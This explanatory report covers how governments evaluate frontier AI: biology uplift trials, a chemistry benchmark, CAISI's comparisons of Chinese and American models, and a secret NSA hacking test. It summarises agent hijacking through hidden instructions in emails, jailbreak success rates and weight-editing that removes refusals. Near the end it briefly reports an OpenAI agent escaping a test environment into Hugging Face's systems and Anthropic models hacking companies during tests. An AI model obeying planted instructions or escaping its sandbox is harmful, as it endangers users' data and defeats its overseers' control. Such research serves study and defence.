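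Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. In the cell-growing task, 69% of people with models succeeded, against 55% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner. The gap was wider and statistically significant among participants who attended nearly every session, but excluding the rest can upset the balance that random assignment created. The researchers also broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, the completion rate was higher in the model group.

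After the trial, the team combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to AI would multiply success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but the upper limit of the range makes a fivefold rise on an average task unlikely.

Records of participants' activity help explain the modest benefit. Models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often made mistakes about sequences and materials in the DNA task. Two in five people in the model group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Those who used models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because watching someone do a delicate job teaches it better than reading about it.

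### The same generation of models on a computer

Zhang and colleagues, from the company Scale AI, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and two universities, got a very different result with tasks done on a computer. Their 57 novices worked through eight sets of biology problems and had up to 13 hours for the longest. Overall, access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%.

Accuracy rose about three and a half times. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure).

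| Task | Internet only | Model and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory trial: all three central tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Laboratory trial: growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Computer study: virology questions | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Computer study: questions on human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| Computer study: long virology design problem | 58.2% | 53.4% |

For the computer study the figures are average scores, and for the laboratory trial they are the share of people who succeeded. On the virology and pathogen questions, novices with models outscored experts, who averaged 22% and 31%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may have held them back. The long design problem was the only task on which models gave no advantage. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they gave everyone the key scientific paper, so novices without models did not have to find it. If so, the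 result shows how much uplift depends on what the comparison group already has.

The design was weaker than the laboratory trial's. Ten people did all the written tests, alternating between working with and without a model, so a few people's habits could affect many of the scores. The other 47 mostly did one coding task each. Some participants had worked on testing language models before, which makes them poor stand-ins for an ordinary amateur but perhaps better ones for a determined attacker. Nearly 90% of the participants with models showed no sign of trouble with the safeguards.

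Both teams used models from the same period, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so a difference in the models is unlikely to explain the contrast. The tasks probably explain more of it. A model can answer a written question itself, and in the computer study models working alone often outscored the novices who were using them, but a model cannot do the physical work of a laboratory experiment. A government that relied on the computer study would see a large danger, while one that relied on the laboratory trial would see a small and uncertain one. Each study covers only part of what an attack requires, because an attacker has to both make a plan and carry it out.

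Neither result covers the models available in December 2026. The laboratory trial began with models available by June 2025, then added GPT-5 at the start of its seventh week and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. All are now at least 15 months old, and Mythos Preview, the Astra models and the others that AISI tested for hacking in 2026 came later. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as the worst that frontier models could do, especially once people add specialised biology tools or get better at using AI.

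### DualChem: a chemistry test without human participants

On 28 October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a chemistry benchmark rather than an uplift study. It is the first product of a research partnership with CAISI that began in February 2025. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 questions on subjects such as designing molecules and making compounds. Experts compiled the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. The questions are "dual-use", meaning the answers could help either a legitimate chemist or someone planning harm. Earlier tests concentrated on openly harmful requests, which are easier for a model to recognise.

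Evaluators using DualChem mark a model's answers for accuracy, compare its judgement of each question's sensitivity with the experts' judgement, and record whether it answers anyway. Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They were typically right about half the time, and the best reached roughly 67%. Their judgements of sensitivity often differed from the experts', and they usually answered even the questions they had identified as dual-use. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit, but found no such pattern.

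DualChem measures a capability (accuracy) and a propensity (willingness to answer). Both affect how dangerous a model is, since a refusal gives a novice no help and a wrong answer may mislead them. Scale presents the benchmark as a way to study how much uplift a novice could get, but it can only support a guess about that, because no novices take part and there is no comparison with a search engine. A model with 67% accuracy might give a novice a great deal of help or almost none, as the biology studies showed.

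The government chose chemistry as DualChem's subject. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train models on them, which lets CAISI reuse them on each new model. DualChem is also fast enough to run each time, which would be impossible with a trial that takes months.

### NIST's draft guide

CAISI is also working on guidance for measuring uplift. On 24 November 2026 it released a first draft, SP 2400-801, which is open for public comment until 22 February 2027. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the draft, which proposes practices for assessing uplift. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the term in the centre's new name. NIST sets standards and does not regulate AI companies, so even a final version would not require a developer to run a trial.

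Shared testing practices could make results easier to compare. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all promised to watch for dangerous assistance from their models, but measure it with different tasks and criteria. If one company compares its model with a search engine and another compares its model with a free older model, equally helpful models will get different uplift figures. Evaluators would also need to agree on how large an uplift matters, because that determines how many people a trial must include.

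### The case against uplift studies

A good trial is expensive. The participants in Cambridge spent more than 20,000 paid hours in the laboratory, and the trial was still too small to answer its main question. Harder and more realistic tasks require even larger groups, because fewer people succeed and a difference is harder to detect. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who run such studies and describes some remedies, including shared libraries of standard tasks. These would save each team from inventing its own tasks, but teams would still need to recruit and pay participants.

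Trials are also slow. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025 and published in February 2026, and developers had released new models before the trial ended. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using past trials to work out how benchmark scores relate to uplift, then predicting a new model's uplift from its scores. Researchers would run human trials only as spot checks or when the prediction crossed a set limit. The idea is sensible, but few sound trials exist to learn from. The laboratory team had picked its models partly for their high benchmark scores, and those scores did not translate into success at lab work.

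The stand-in task may be a poor guide to the real one. Participants in the laboratory trial did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the separate tasks into one project, so a novice who succeeded in the trial might still fail at the whole project. The trial could also understate the risk, because a real attacker might have a year instead of eight weeks, along with accomplices and a strong motive. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest checking how well performance on one harmless task predicts performance on similar ones before drawing conclusions about a dangerous task. Their example of a pass mark would accept a stand-in that explains only just over a quarter of the variation in results.

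Secrecy limits what outsiders can check. To avoid guiding attackers, Zhang and colleagues published overall results and left out operational details. An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security weighed the risks of publishing Hong and colleagues' trial and approved publication. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI companies, helped to fund that trial and had a representative on the board, but had no authority over the design. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that government institutes such as AISI and CAISI keep confidential registers of planned trials and arrange independent reviews of the methods beforehand. Reviewers with clearance could then examine a dangerous stand-in task in full, but everyone else would have to trust their judgement.

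## United States: scoring Chinese and American models

CAISI does much of the same work as AISI, but the US government has also asked it to measure how American AI compares with its foreign rivals. The same test can help assess risk and rank models, but a model's rank doesn't show how much harm it could do. A model months behind the American leaders may still be able to break into a small company's network.

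### How competition entered the mandate

The US AI Safety Institute drafted guidelines and, with its British counterpart, tested a model before its release, according to NIST. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established the institute as CAISI, dropping the word "safety" from its name.

A month later, President Trump's AI Action Plan changed the direction of CAISI's published work. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the plan directs CAISI to study frontier models from China and publish evaluations of them. CAISI must also compare American systems with those of "adversary" countries, track the adoption of foreign systems and assess the state of international competition. Its remit includes security flaws and "malign foreign influence" in rivals' systems.

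The present mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, keeps these duties. On national security, the centre is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as hacking, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It is also to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and to help ensure American dominance of international standards.

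A government has good reasons to measure its rivals' models. American companies already use Chinese models and need to know their flaws. And if a Chinese developer gives away a model that can hack as well as the best American one, filters on the American model no longer keep that ability from attackers. But CAISI must also promote American technology, which gives it an interest in finding American models ahead. That makes its method, and how far outsiders can check it, more important, though it is not evidence that its measurements are wrong.

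### From test results to points

Percentages are awkward for comparing models because they count easy and hard tasks equally and can't be used to rank models that were given different tests. CAISI therefore uses an approach inspired by item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. In an exam, the pattern of right and wrong answers across a group of students shows how able each student is and how hard each question is. CAISI treats models as the students and the tasks in its benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) as the questions.

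Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The model solves the task with probability

p = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

If ability (θ) equals difficulty (δ), the model succeeds half the time. The probability of success approaches 1 as ability rises above difficulty and 0 as it falls below. Nobody can observe θ or δ directly, so CAISI finds the values that best fit a large grid of results.

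Under this formula, the odds (the chance of success over that of failure) are e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, dividing one model's odds by the other's cancels δ and leaves e^(θ₁ − θ₂). A given lead in ability therefore multiplies the odds by the same amount on every task, easy or hard. CAISI rescales ability so that 400 points correspond to a factor of ten:

ratio of odds = 10^(difference in points / 400)

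CAISI (2026) published its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026. It gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 1260 and V4 Pro 800. This 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times V4 Pro's (10^(460/400) ≈ 14). On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 therefore succeeds about 93% of the time.

| V4 Pro's chance of solving a task | GPT-5.5's chance, according to the formula |
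|---|---|
| 1% | 12% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% |

GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 Pro makes the most practical difference on tasks that are moderately difficult for V4 Pro. On tasks that V4 Pro almost always completes, GPT-5.5 has little room to do better.

Each score has a margin of error of 28 points either way. If the two errors are independent, the true gap is probably between 420 and 500 points, and the odds differ by a factor of 11 to 18. But those margins are only meaningful if a single number can describe a model's ability at everything, and a single number fits these results poorly. V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one mathematics contest, but V4 Pro solved only 32% of a set of hacking challenges, while GPT-5.5 solved 71%. The hacking result is much more relevant to anyone worried about cyberattacks.

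To measure the gap in time, CAISI plots scores against release dates and fits a straight line through each country's frontier models, meaning those that scored higher than every earlier model from the same country. The lag is the horizontal distance between the two lines. In May 2026, CAISI estimated the lag at about eight months.

### The first report on DeepSeek

CAISI published its first large comparison on 30 September 2025. It tested three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The findings covered what the models could do, how well they resisted attacks on their own users, and how readily they helped people who wanted to harm others.

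The best American model beat DeepSeek's best on almost every capability benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

The security tests covered agent hijacking, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email, to try to make the agent obey them instead of its user. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to obey such instructions as agents running on American frontier models. Hijacking first harms the person or company using the model. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on their users' login details.

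CAISI tested the safeguards that keep users from harming other people with a model. With a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

Lutnick said the report showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, because it came from three models by one Chinese company, and a model from another Chinese company later did much better on security. The report also showed that downloads of DeepSeek's models on sharing platforms had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, despite their poor results. A flaw in a model does more damage as more people use it.

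### A cheaper rival

The 2025 report also found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek to reach a similar level of performance across 13 benchmarks. But in the V4 Pro evaluation seven months later, V4 Pro cost less than its American comparator, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks. It ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

To choose a comparator, CAISI excluded American models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or charged significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. It then compared the cost of each model on the tasks both had solved. The result depends on more than list prices. DeepSeek charged more than twice as much as OpenAI for new input ($1.74 per million tokens against $0.75), but about a fifth as much for stored input, and less for output. An agent sends much of the same text back to the model at every step, so a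 low price for stored input can outweigh a high price for new input.

The two reports used different models and tests, so comparing them doesn't show how far prices moved. The reversal matters to attackers as well as to companies choosing a supplier. CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro covered capability and cost but included no results on hijacking or safeguards.

### Safeguards off, safeguards on

CAISI examined all three subjects again in July, after the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also lists which safeguards were running in each test.

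Model-level safeguards are the refusals a model learned in training, which are part of its weights. System-level safeguards are filters and similar tools that a company runs around the model on its own servers. For capability tests, CAISI used versions of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview without the system-level safeguards. With filters on, a blocked hacking task would count as a failure even if the model could have done it. Leaving them on would also have distorted the comparison with the Chinese models, which CAISI ran on its own servers without such filters.

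For safeguard tests, CAISI switched the filters back on, because it wanted to learn what a member of the public could get from the model. It tested the American models as their developers offer them and added no filters to the Chinese ones. The latter choice suits a threat model in which an attacker downloads the weights. It fits less well when someone uses Z.ai's own online service, which CAISI did not test and which it acknowledges might give different results.

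Neither arrangement removed the refusals the models had learned in training, and CAISI did not test any model after "abliteration", which edits the weights to remove refusals. A model that declined a task could therefore have scored below its real ability. The safeguard results for open-weight models are also limited, as they cover only misuse through prompts.

### GLM-5.2: better defended against strangers than against its user

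CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June 2026. It performed about as well overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and about as well in hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older.

One of the hacking tests was ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs embedded in web pages. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, then tries to build the most powerful attack it can. The score is the share of 16 milestones that the model reaches, ranging from crashing the program to running any code the attacker likes. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, against 38% for Opus 4.8, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview.

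GLM-5.2 did well on security. CAISI's testers tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents, and none succeeded. They also used an automated system that kept devising new attacks against each model. GLM-5.2 resisted more of these attacks than the other open-weight models, though fewer than the American closed ones.

The safeguard results were mixed and show how much the wording of a request matters. CAISI gave the model 30 requests for help with hacking that had an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them, even when the testers added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused, over as many as 300 messages, on ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve building working attacks without stating a criminal purpose. Criminals can also leave their purpose unstated, but a developer cannot simply block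 all such work, because security staff build attacks to test their own systems.

GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models. CAISI measured whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but did not check accuracy. The result is therefore evidence of how willing the model is to answer, and a long answer full of mistakes would count against it as much as a correct one.

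### Kimi K3 and one success in ten

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI published joint results on 23 July, in time to inform defenders before anyone could download the model. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), they could run only a selection of tests for this early assessment because of how the model was hosted, and its aggregate hacking score came from ExploitBench alone.

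Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21% earlier the same month, so a difference of a few points between two evaluations should not carry much weight. On "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models.

Kimi K3 took over the whole network in one of its ten runs. Ten runs are far too few to establish a success rate, and the 95% interval is roughly 0% to 45%. If the true rate were 45%, a model would succeed at most once in ten runs only about 2% of the time. If the true rate were 0.25%, the chance of at least one success would also be about 2%. Exact probabilities are needed here because the approximation used earlier for uplift trials breaks down with so few successes and would allow a success rate below zero.

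The strongest American models finished the network in six and seven of their ten runs. The interval for six successes is about 26% to 88%, which overlaps with Kimi K3's, so the finishing rates alone are weak evidence that Kimi K3 was behind. The average number of steps is more informative because every run contributes to it, including the nine that Kimi K3 did not finish. ExploitBench also separates the models more clearly. The most serious outcome it measures is running any code the attacker chooses. Kimi K3 achieved this on none of the 41 flaws, while the best models averaged 20. With no successes in 41 attempts, the upper end of Kimi K3's interval is only about 9%.

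For an assessment of harm, however, the single success matters because it proves that the model can carry out the whole attack. The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business systems on its own, if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. An attacker can also try again. If the true success rate is 10%, ten independent attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success, and if it is 1%, they give about a 10% chance. Repeated attempts might set off an alarm on a defended network, though.

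Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either the exploits or the attack on the network.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). CAISI's assessment followed on 17 September, almost three weeks after the weights became public. CAISI identified GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026).

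The most specific figures on GLM-5.3's safeguards come from Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic. With simple techniques, they got past the safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells closed models and benefits if customers distrust free ones, so these figures need independent confirmation. They are consistent with CAISI's earlier finding that GLM-5.2 never refused to build an exploit. Fasano and colleagues also acknowledge that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders secure their systems.

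### Is the lag really eight months?

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. But CAISI scored V4 Pro 199 points below Opus 4.6, a gap that would give Opus 4.6 three times V4 Pro's odds of solving a task. Z.ai made a claim similar to DeepSeek's for GLM-5.2, placing its coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

Some outside evaluators also found a smaller gap. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) describes evaluations by Graphistry and Semgrep in which GLM-5.2 matched leading American models at investigating security incidents and finding flaws. The same week, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported confusion across the industry over how to measure AI risk.

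CAISI has two main answers. It committed to a set of benchmarks before seeing the results, so it could not drop the ones on which V4 Pro did well. The set also includes tests that developers could not have trained on. PortBench, for example, is an unpublished CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. Another is a version of ARC-AGI-2, a collection of abstract puzzles, that at most a limited number of outsiders have seen.

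| Benchmark | Access to the tasks | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, abstract puzzles | Restricted | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench, rewriting programs | Private | 78% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond, hacking | Public | 71% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, repairing software | Public | 81% | 74% |
| FrontierScience, science problems | Public | 79% | 74% |
| PUMaC 2024, mathematics contest | Public | 96% | 96% |

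These results make it unlikely that DeepSeek had caught up. The gap is wide on both tests with hidden tasks, as one would expect if V4 Pro's developers had tuned it to well-known benchmarks. But memorised answers cannot fully explain the gap, because it is widest on a public hacking test. That result is less certain, since CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the test's tasks and estimated the rest.

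Fixing the list of tests in advance prevents one kind of bias, but whoever draws up the list still decides which skills count. CAISI gave equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and a different choice would have produced a different lag. The US frontier rose by roughly 460 points in the eight months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or nearly 60 a month. A set of tests on which V4 Pro scored 100 points higher would therefore cut the lag by almost two months. Outsiders cannot judge whether PortBench favours American models without seeing it, and publishing it would ruin it as a hidden test.

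The scores could also depend on elicitation, meaning how well a test draws out what a model can do. CAISI gave every model the same basic agent software and token budget, which treats the models equally but may handicap one that its developer built to work with other tools. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used a prompt that Z.ai recommended, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. For V4 Pro, CAISI checked its set-up by reproducing DeepSeek's own score on a set of science questions. This rules out a badly installed model, but a question-and-answer test can't show whether the agent software brought out the model's best work on long tasks.

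Other estimates of the lag, most of them for hacking alone, cluster a little lower.

| Source of the estimate | Chinese model | Subject | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | Benchmarks it chose | 2 months |
| CAISI | V4 Pro | Five subjects | 8 months |
| AISI | V4 Pro | Hacking, short tasks | 5 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
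| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The last estimate comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research organisation Epoch AI. It would place GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of early 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. But Fasano and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as a sign that models with abilities like Mythos Preview's have reached the public. Both can be partly right, because a model may be able to build complete attacks, but less reliably than Mythos Preview does.

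The AI Security Institute's estimates carry particular weight here because the institute used different tasks from CAISI's and has no instruction to measure American leadership. On short hacking tasks, it matched GLM-5.2 to Opus 4.6, the same model CAISI had chosen. The agreement suggests that CAISI's method is sound for hacking, and that the "eight months" is a broad average for one model in the spring of 2026. A defender who expected to have eight months to prepare for the next hacking model would have overestimated the time by several months.

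The comparison with V4 Pro also covered only publicly released models, so it excluded Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had made available only to selected defenders. Counting unreleased models would lengthen the American lead.

### Testing for buyers

Governments also buy AI, so they need to know whether a product does the job. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in July 2026 NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation, a programme that uses exclusive data to grade how well models perform in selected areas. The reasoning is the same as for PortBench.

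CAISI has a separate agreement with the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the federal government. CAISI agreed to help evaluate models during procurement for USAi, a platform that gives federal agencies access to AI tools. This could give CAISI's test results a consequence that AISI's lack, because an agency can decline to buy a model that does badly, and a developer that wants the contract has a reason to fix the fault.

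A purchaser's interests cover only some of the harms a model can cause. An office that lets an agent read its email has good reason to test for hijacking, because a hijacked agent could leak its files. It has much less reason to test whether the same model would help a stranger build a weapon, since refusing to buy the model would not keep it from the stranger. But procurement tests could detect harms that national security testing leaves out. For example, an agency that used a model to sort benefit claims could choose to test whether the model wrongly rejected some groups more often than others.

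## United States: a secret threshold for hacking ability

CAISI tests many skills and explains its methods publicly. On 2 June 2026, President Trump ordered a test that covers only hacking and whose contents are secret. Executive Order 14409 has the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models hack well enough to need special handling before release. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks.

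### What prompted the order

Until the spring of 2026, the White House favoured rapid development without guardrails to beat China. Anthropic's model Mythos Preview changed that position. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that Anthropic announced the model could exploit flaws in major operating systems and applications on its own. The company had shared it with 50 organisations so they could find and repair flaws in their software. When Anthropic planned to add another 70, the White House objected, citing national security and doubting that the company had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government.

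Both sides had a point. Each organisation with access to the model can use it to repair its own systems, but is also another place where someone could steal or misuse that access.

Officials considered several ways to test such models. In late April the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy for the president, met with technology companies to discuss Mythos Preview and similar systems. According to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026), one plan would have required the Pentagon to test any model deployed to federal, state or local government. On 5 May, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change of approach. A month later, the order gave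 the leading role to the NSA, part of the Pentagon.

### How the order works

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to build a test and design a voluntary framework around it. For a company that takes part, the process would work roughly as follows.

1. The developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
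2. Officials assess the model's hacking ability with a classified test. The director of the NSA decides whether it qualifies, after consulting other officials.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems.
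5. The developer releases the model more widely when it chooses.

The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, so the public may have to wait much longer. News reports, including JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*, often describe the 30 days as a period before public release. The order also rules out using this process to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

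The Treasury, the Department of War (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) build the test together. They consult the director of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, but the order does not name NIST among those the NSA director must consult about a designation. The order is somewhat unclear about whether the NSA director sets the threshold as well as judging each model against it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads the order as giving the director both powers.

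The test measures a capability, while much of the rest of the order aims to keep that capability from causing harm. The order sets up a clearinghouse in which government and companies look for flaws, confirm them and coordinate repairs. It also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. Prosecutors are to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers.

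### Ninety days or thirty

According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the White House postponed the signing, and an earlier draft reportedly gave the government 90 days with a model. Gizmodo does not say why this period was shortened. The order's opening section criticises "overly burdensome regulation", which may explain the change.

A longer window gives testers more time for elicitation, which helped in AISI's two-week experiment, but trusted partners have to wait while the government tests. If a comparable open-weight model appeared four months after the closed one was ready, a 90-day hold would leave defenders about one month to use the closed model first, compared with about three months under a 30-day hold.

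The hacking ability of frontier models also grows during the wait. In May, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it grows by about 16% in 30 days and 55% in 90.

### The pause in CAISI's public reports

On 9 June, a week after the order, The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies put the order into effect. According to Gizmodo's summary, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was among the officials who gave the instruction, and CAISI was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman replied only that many agencies contribute to the president's AI agenda.

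Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to the White House asking it to let CAISI publish again (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had warned American businesses about unsafe models. He supported the NSA's role and wanted it to work with CAISI.

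CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, less than six weeks after the newspaper's report, and then published assessments of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. All three models are Chinese, so either the pause ended within weeks or it never applied to Chinese models. NIST's list of the centre's publications shows no assessment of an American model since June, though CAISI has also released guidance, including the draft on uplift and a set of practices for handling incidents during training and testing.

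The public lost less than the news suggested, because CAISI's earlier reports had also concentrated on Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, on a model that Moonshot AI released in November 2025, came between CAISI's two reports on DeepSeek's models. The main exception on NIST's list is a test that CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, carried out with Britain before a model's release. The later reports use American models as a yardstick for Chinese ones. The text of the Kimi K3 assessment gives only the average for the strongest American models on the simulated company network, without naming them.

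### Forty evaluations, mostly unpublished

Critics of the pause sometimes cited a figure of 40 evaluations. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) described a "public track record" of more than forty. The number comes from NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, issued on 5 May, which reports that CAISI had "completed" more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. Only a handful have appeared as public reports.

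The unpublished tests may still have been useful. Developers frequently gave CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, and specialists from other agencies could take part and comment on the results. The agreements also allowed testing in classified settings. A developer can fix a weakness that CAISI reports privately, but outsiders cannot learn from a private report whether the developer did so or whether a buyer of the model should worry.

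### A ban ten days after the order

The order did not give the government power to withdraw a model, but within ten days the government had forced one offline. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* explains that Fable 5 was a version of Claude Mythos with safeguards, while vetted organisations used Mythos without them. On 12 June the government restricted Fable 5 because someone found a jailbreak that exposed its hacking ability.

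Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using the model. Anthropic disabled the model, and PBS News Hour's *Anthropic disables AI model after U.S. security directive* (2026) called the government's move unprecedented. SecureWorld's *Alert* reports that Anthropic complied within hours but disputed how serious the jailbreak was, and that the White House adviser David Sacks blamed the company for refusing to fix the jailbreak on the government's terms. On 26 June the commerce secretary allowed about 100 vetted American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted its restrictions on Fable 5 by 30 June, and Anthropic restored it worldwide the next day. The government also restricted access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

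A capability threshold would not have revealed this problem. If Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same underlying skill, they fall on the same side of the threshold, and the difference in danger comes from the safeguards.

The ban also makes the new framework look less voluntary. A developer that has seen the government take a model offline has good reason to show officials its next model early. The law firm Ropes & Gray had warned that voluntary arrangements with wide participation tend to become a standard that companies feel obliged to meet.

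### A finished framework that outsiders cannot read

The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed break-ins by their own systems (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). Anthropic's models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests, and an OpenAI agent had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The White House did not explain which measures the new tests would use or how it would report the results.

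OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft of the framework, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). Officials went through the finished version with companies the next day. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Microsoft among those present, and staff from the chipmaker Nvidia also took part. Companies that were not invited did not learn what the framework contained.

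| Part of the system | What the public can see |
|---|---|
| Executive order | Full text |
| Hacking test | Classified |
| Threshold for a covered frontier model | Classified |
| Framework for companies | Unclassified but unpublished |
| Criteria for trusted partners | None published |
| CAISI's assessments of Chinese models | Published |

The order does not require the White House to publish the framework. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), the framework was expected to contain rules on confidentiality, intellectual property and the risk of an insider leaking a model. It was unclear whether an allied government could become a trusted partner. This matters to Britain, for example, because its hospitals and banks run much of the same software as American ones.

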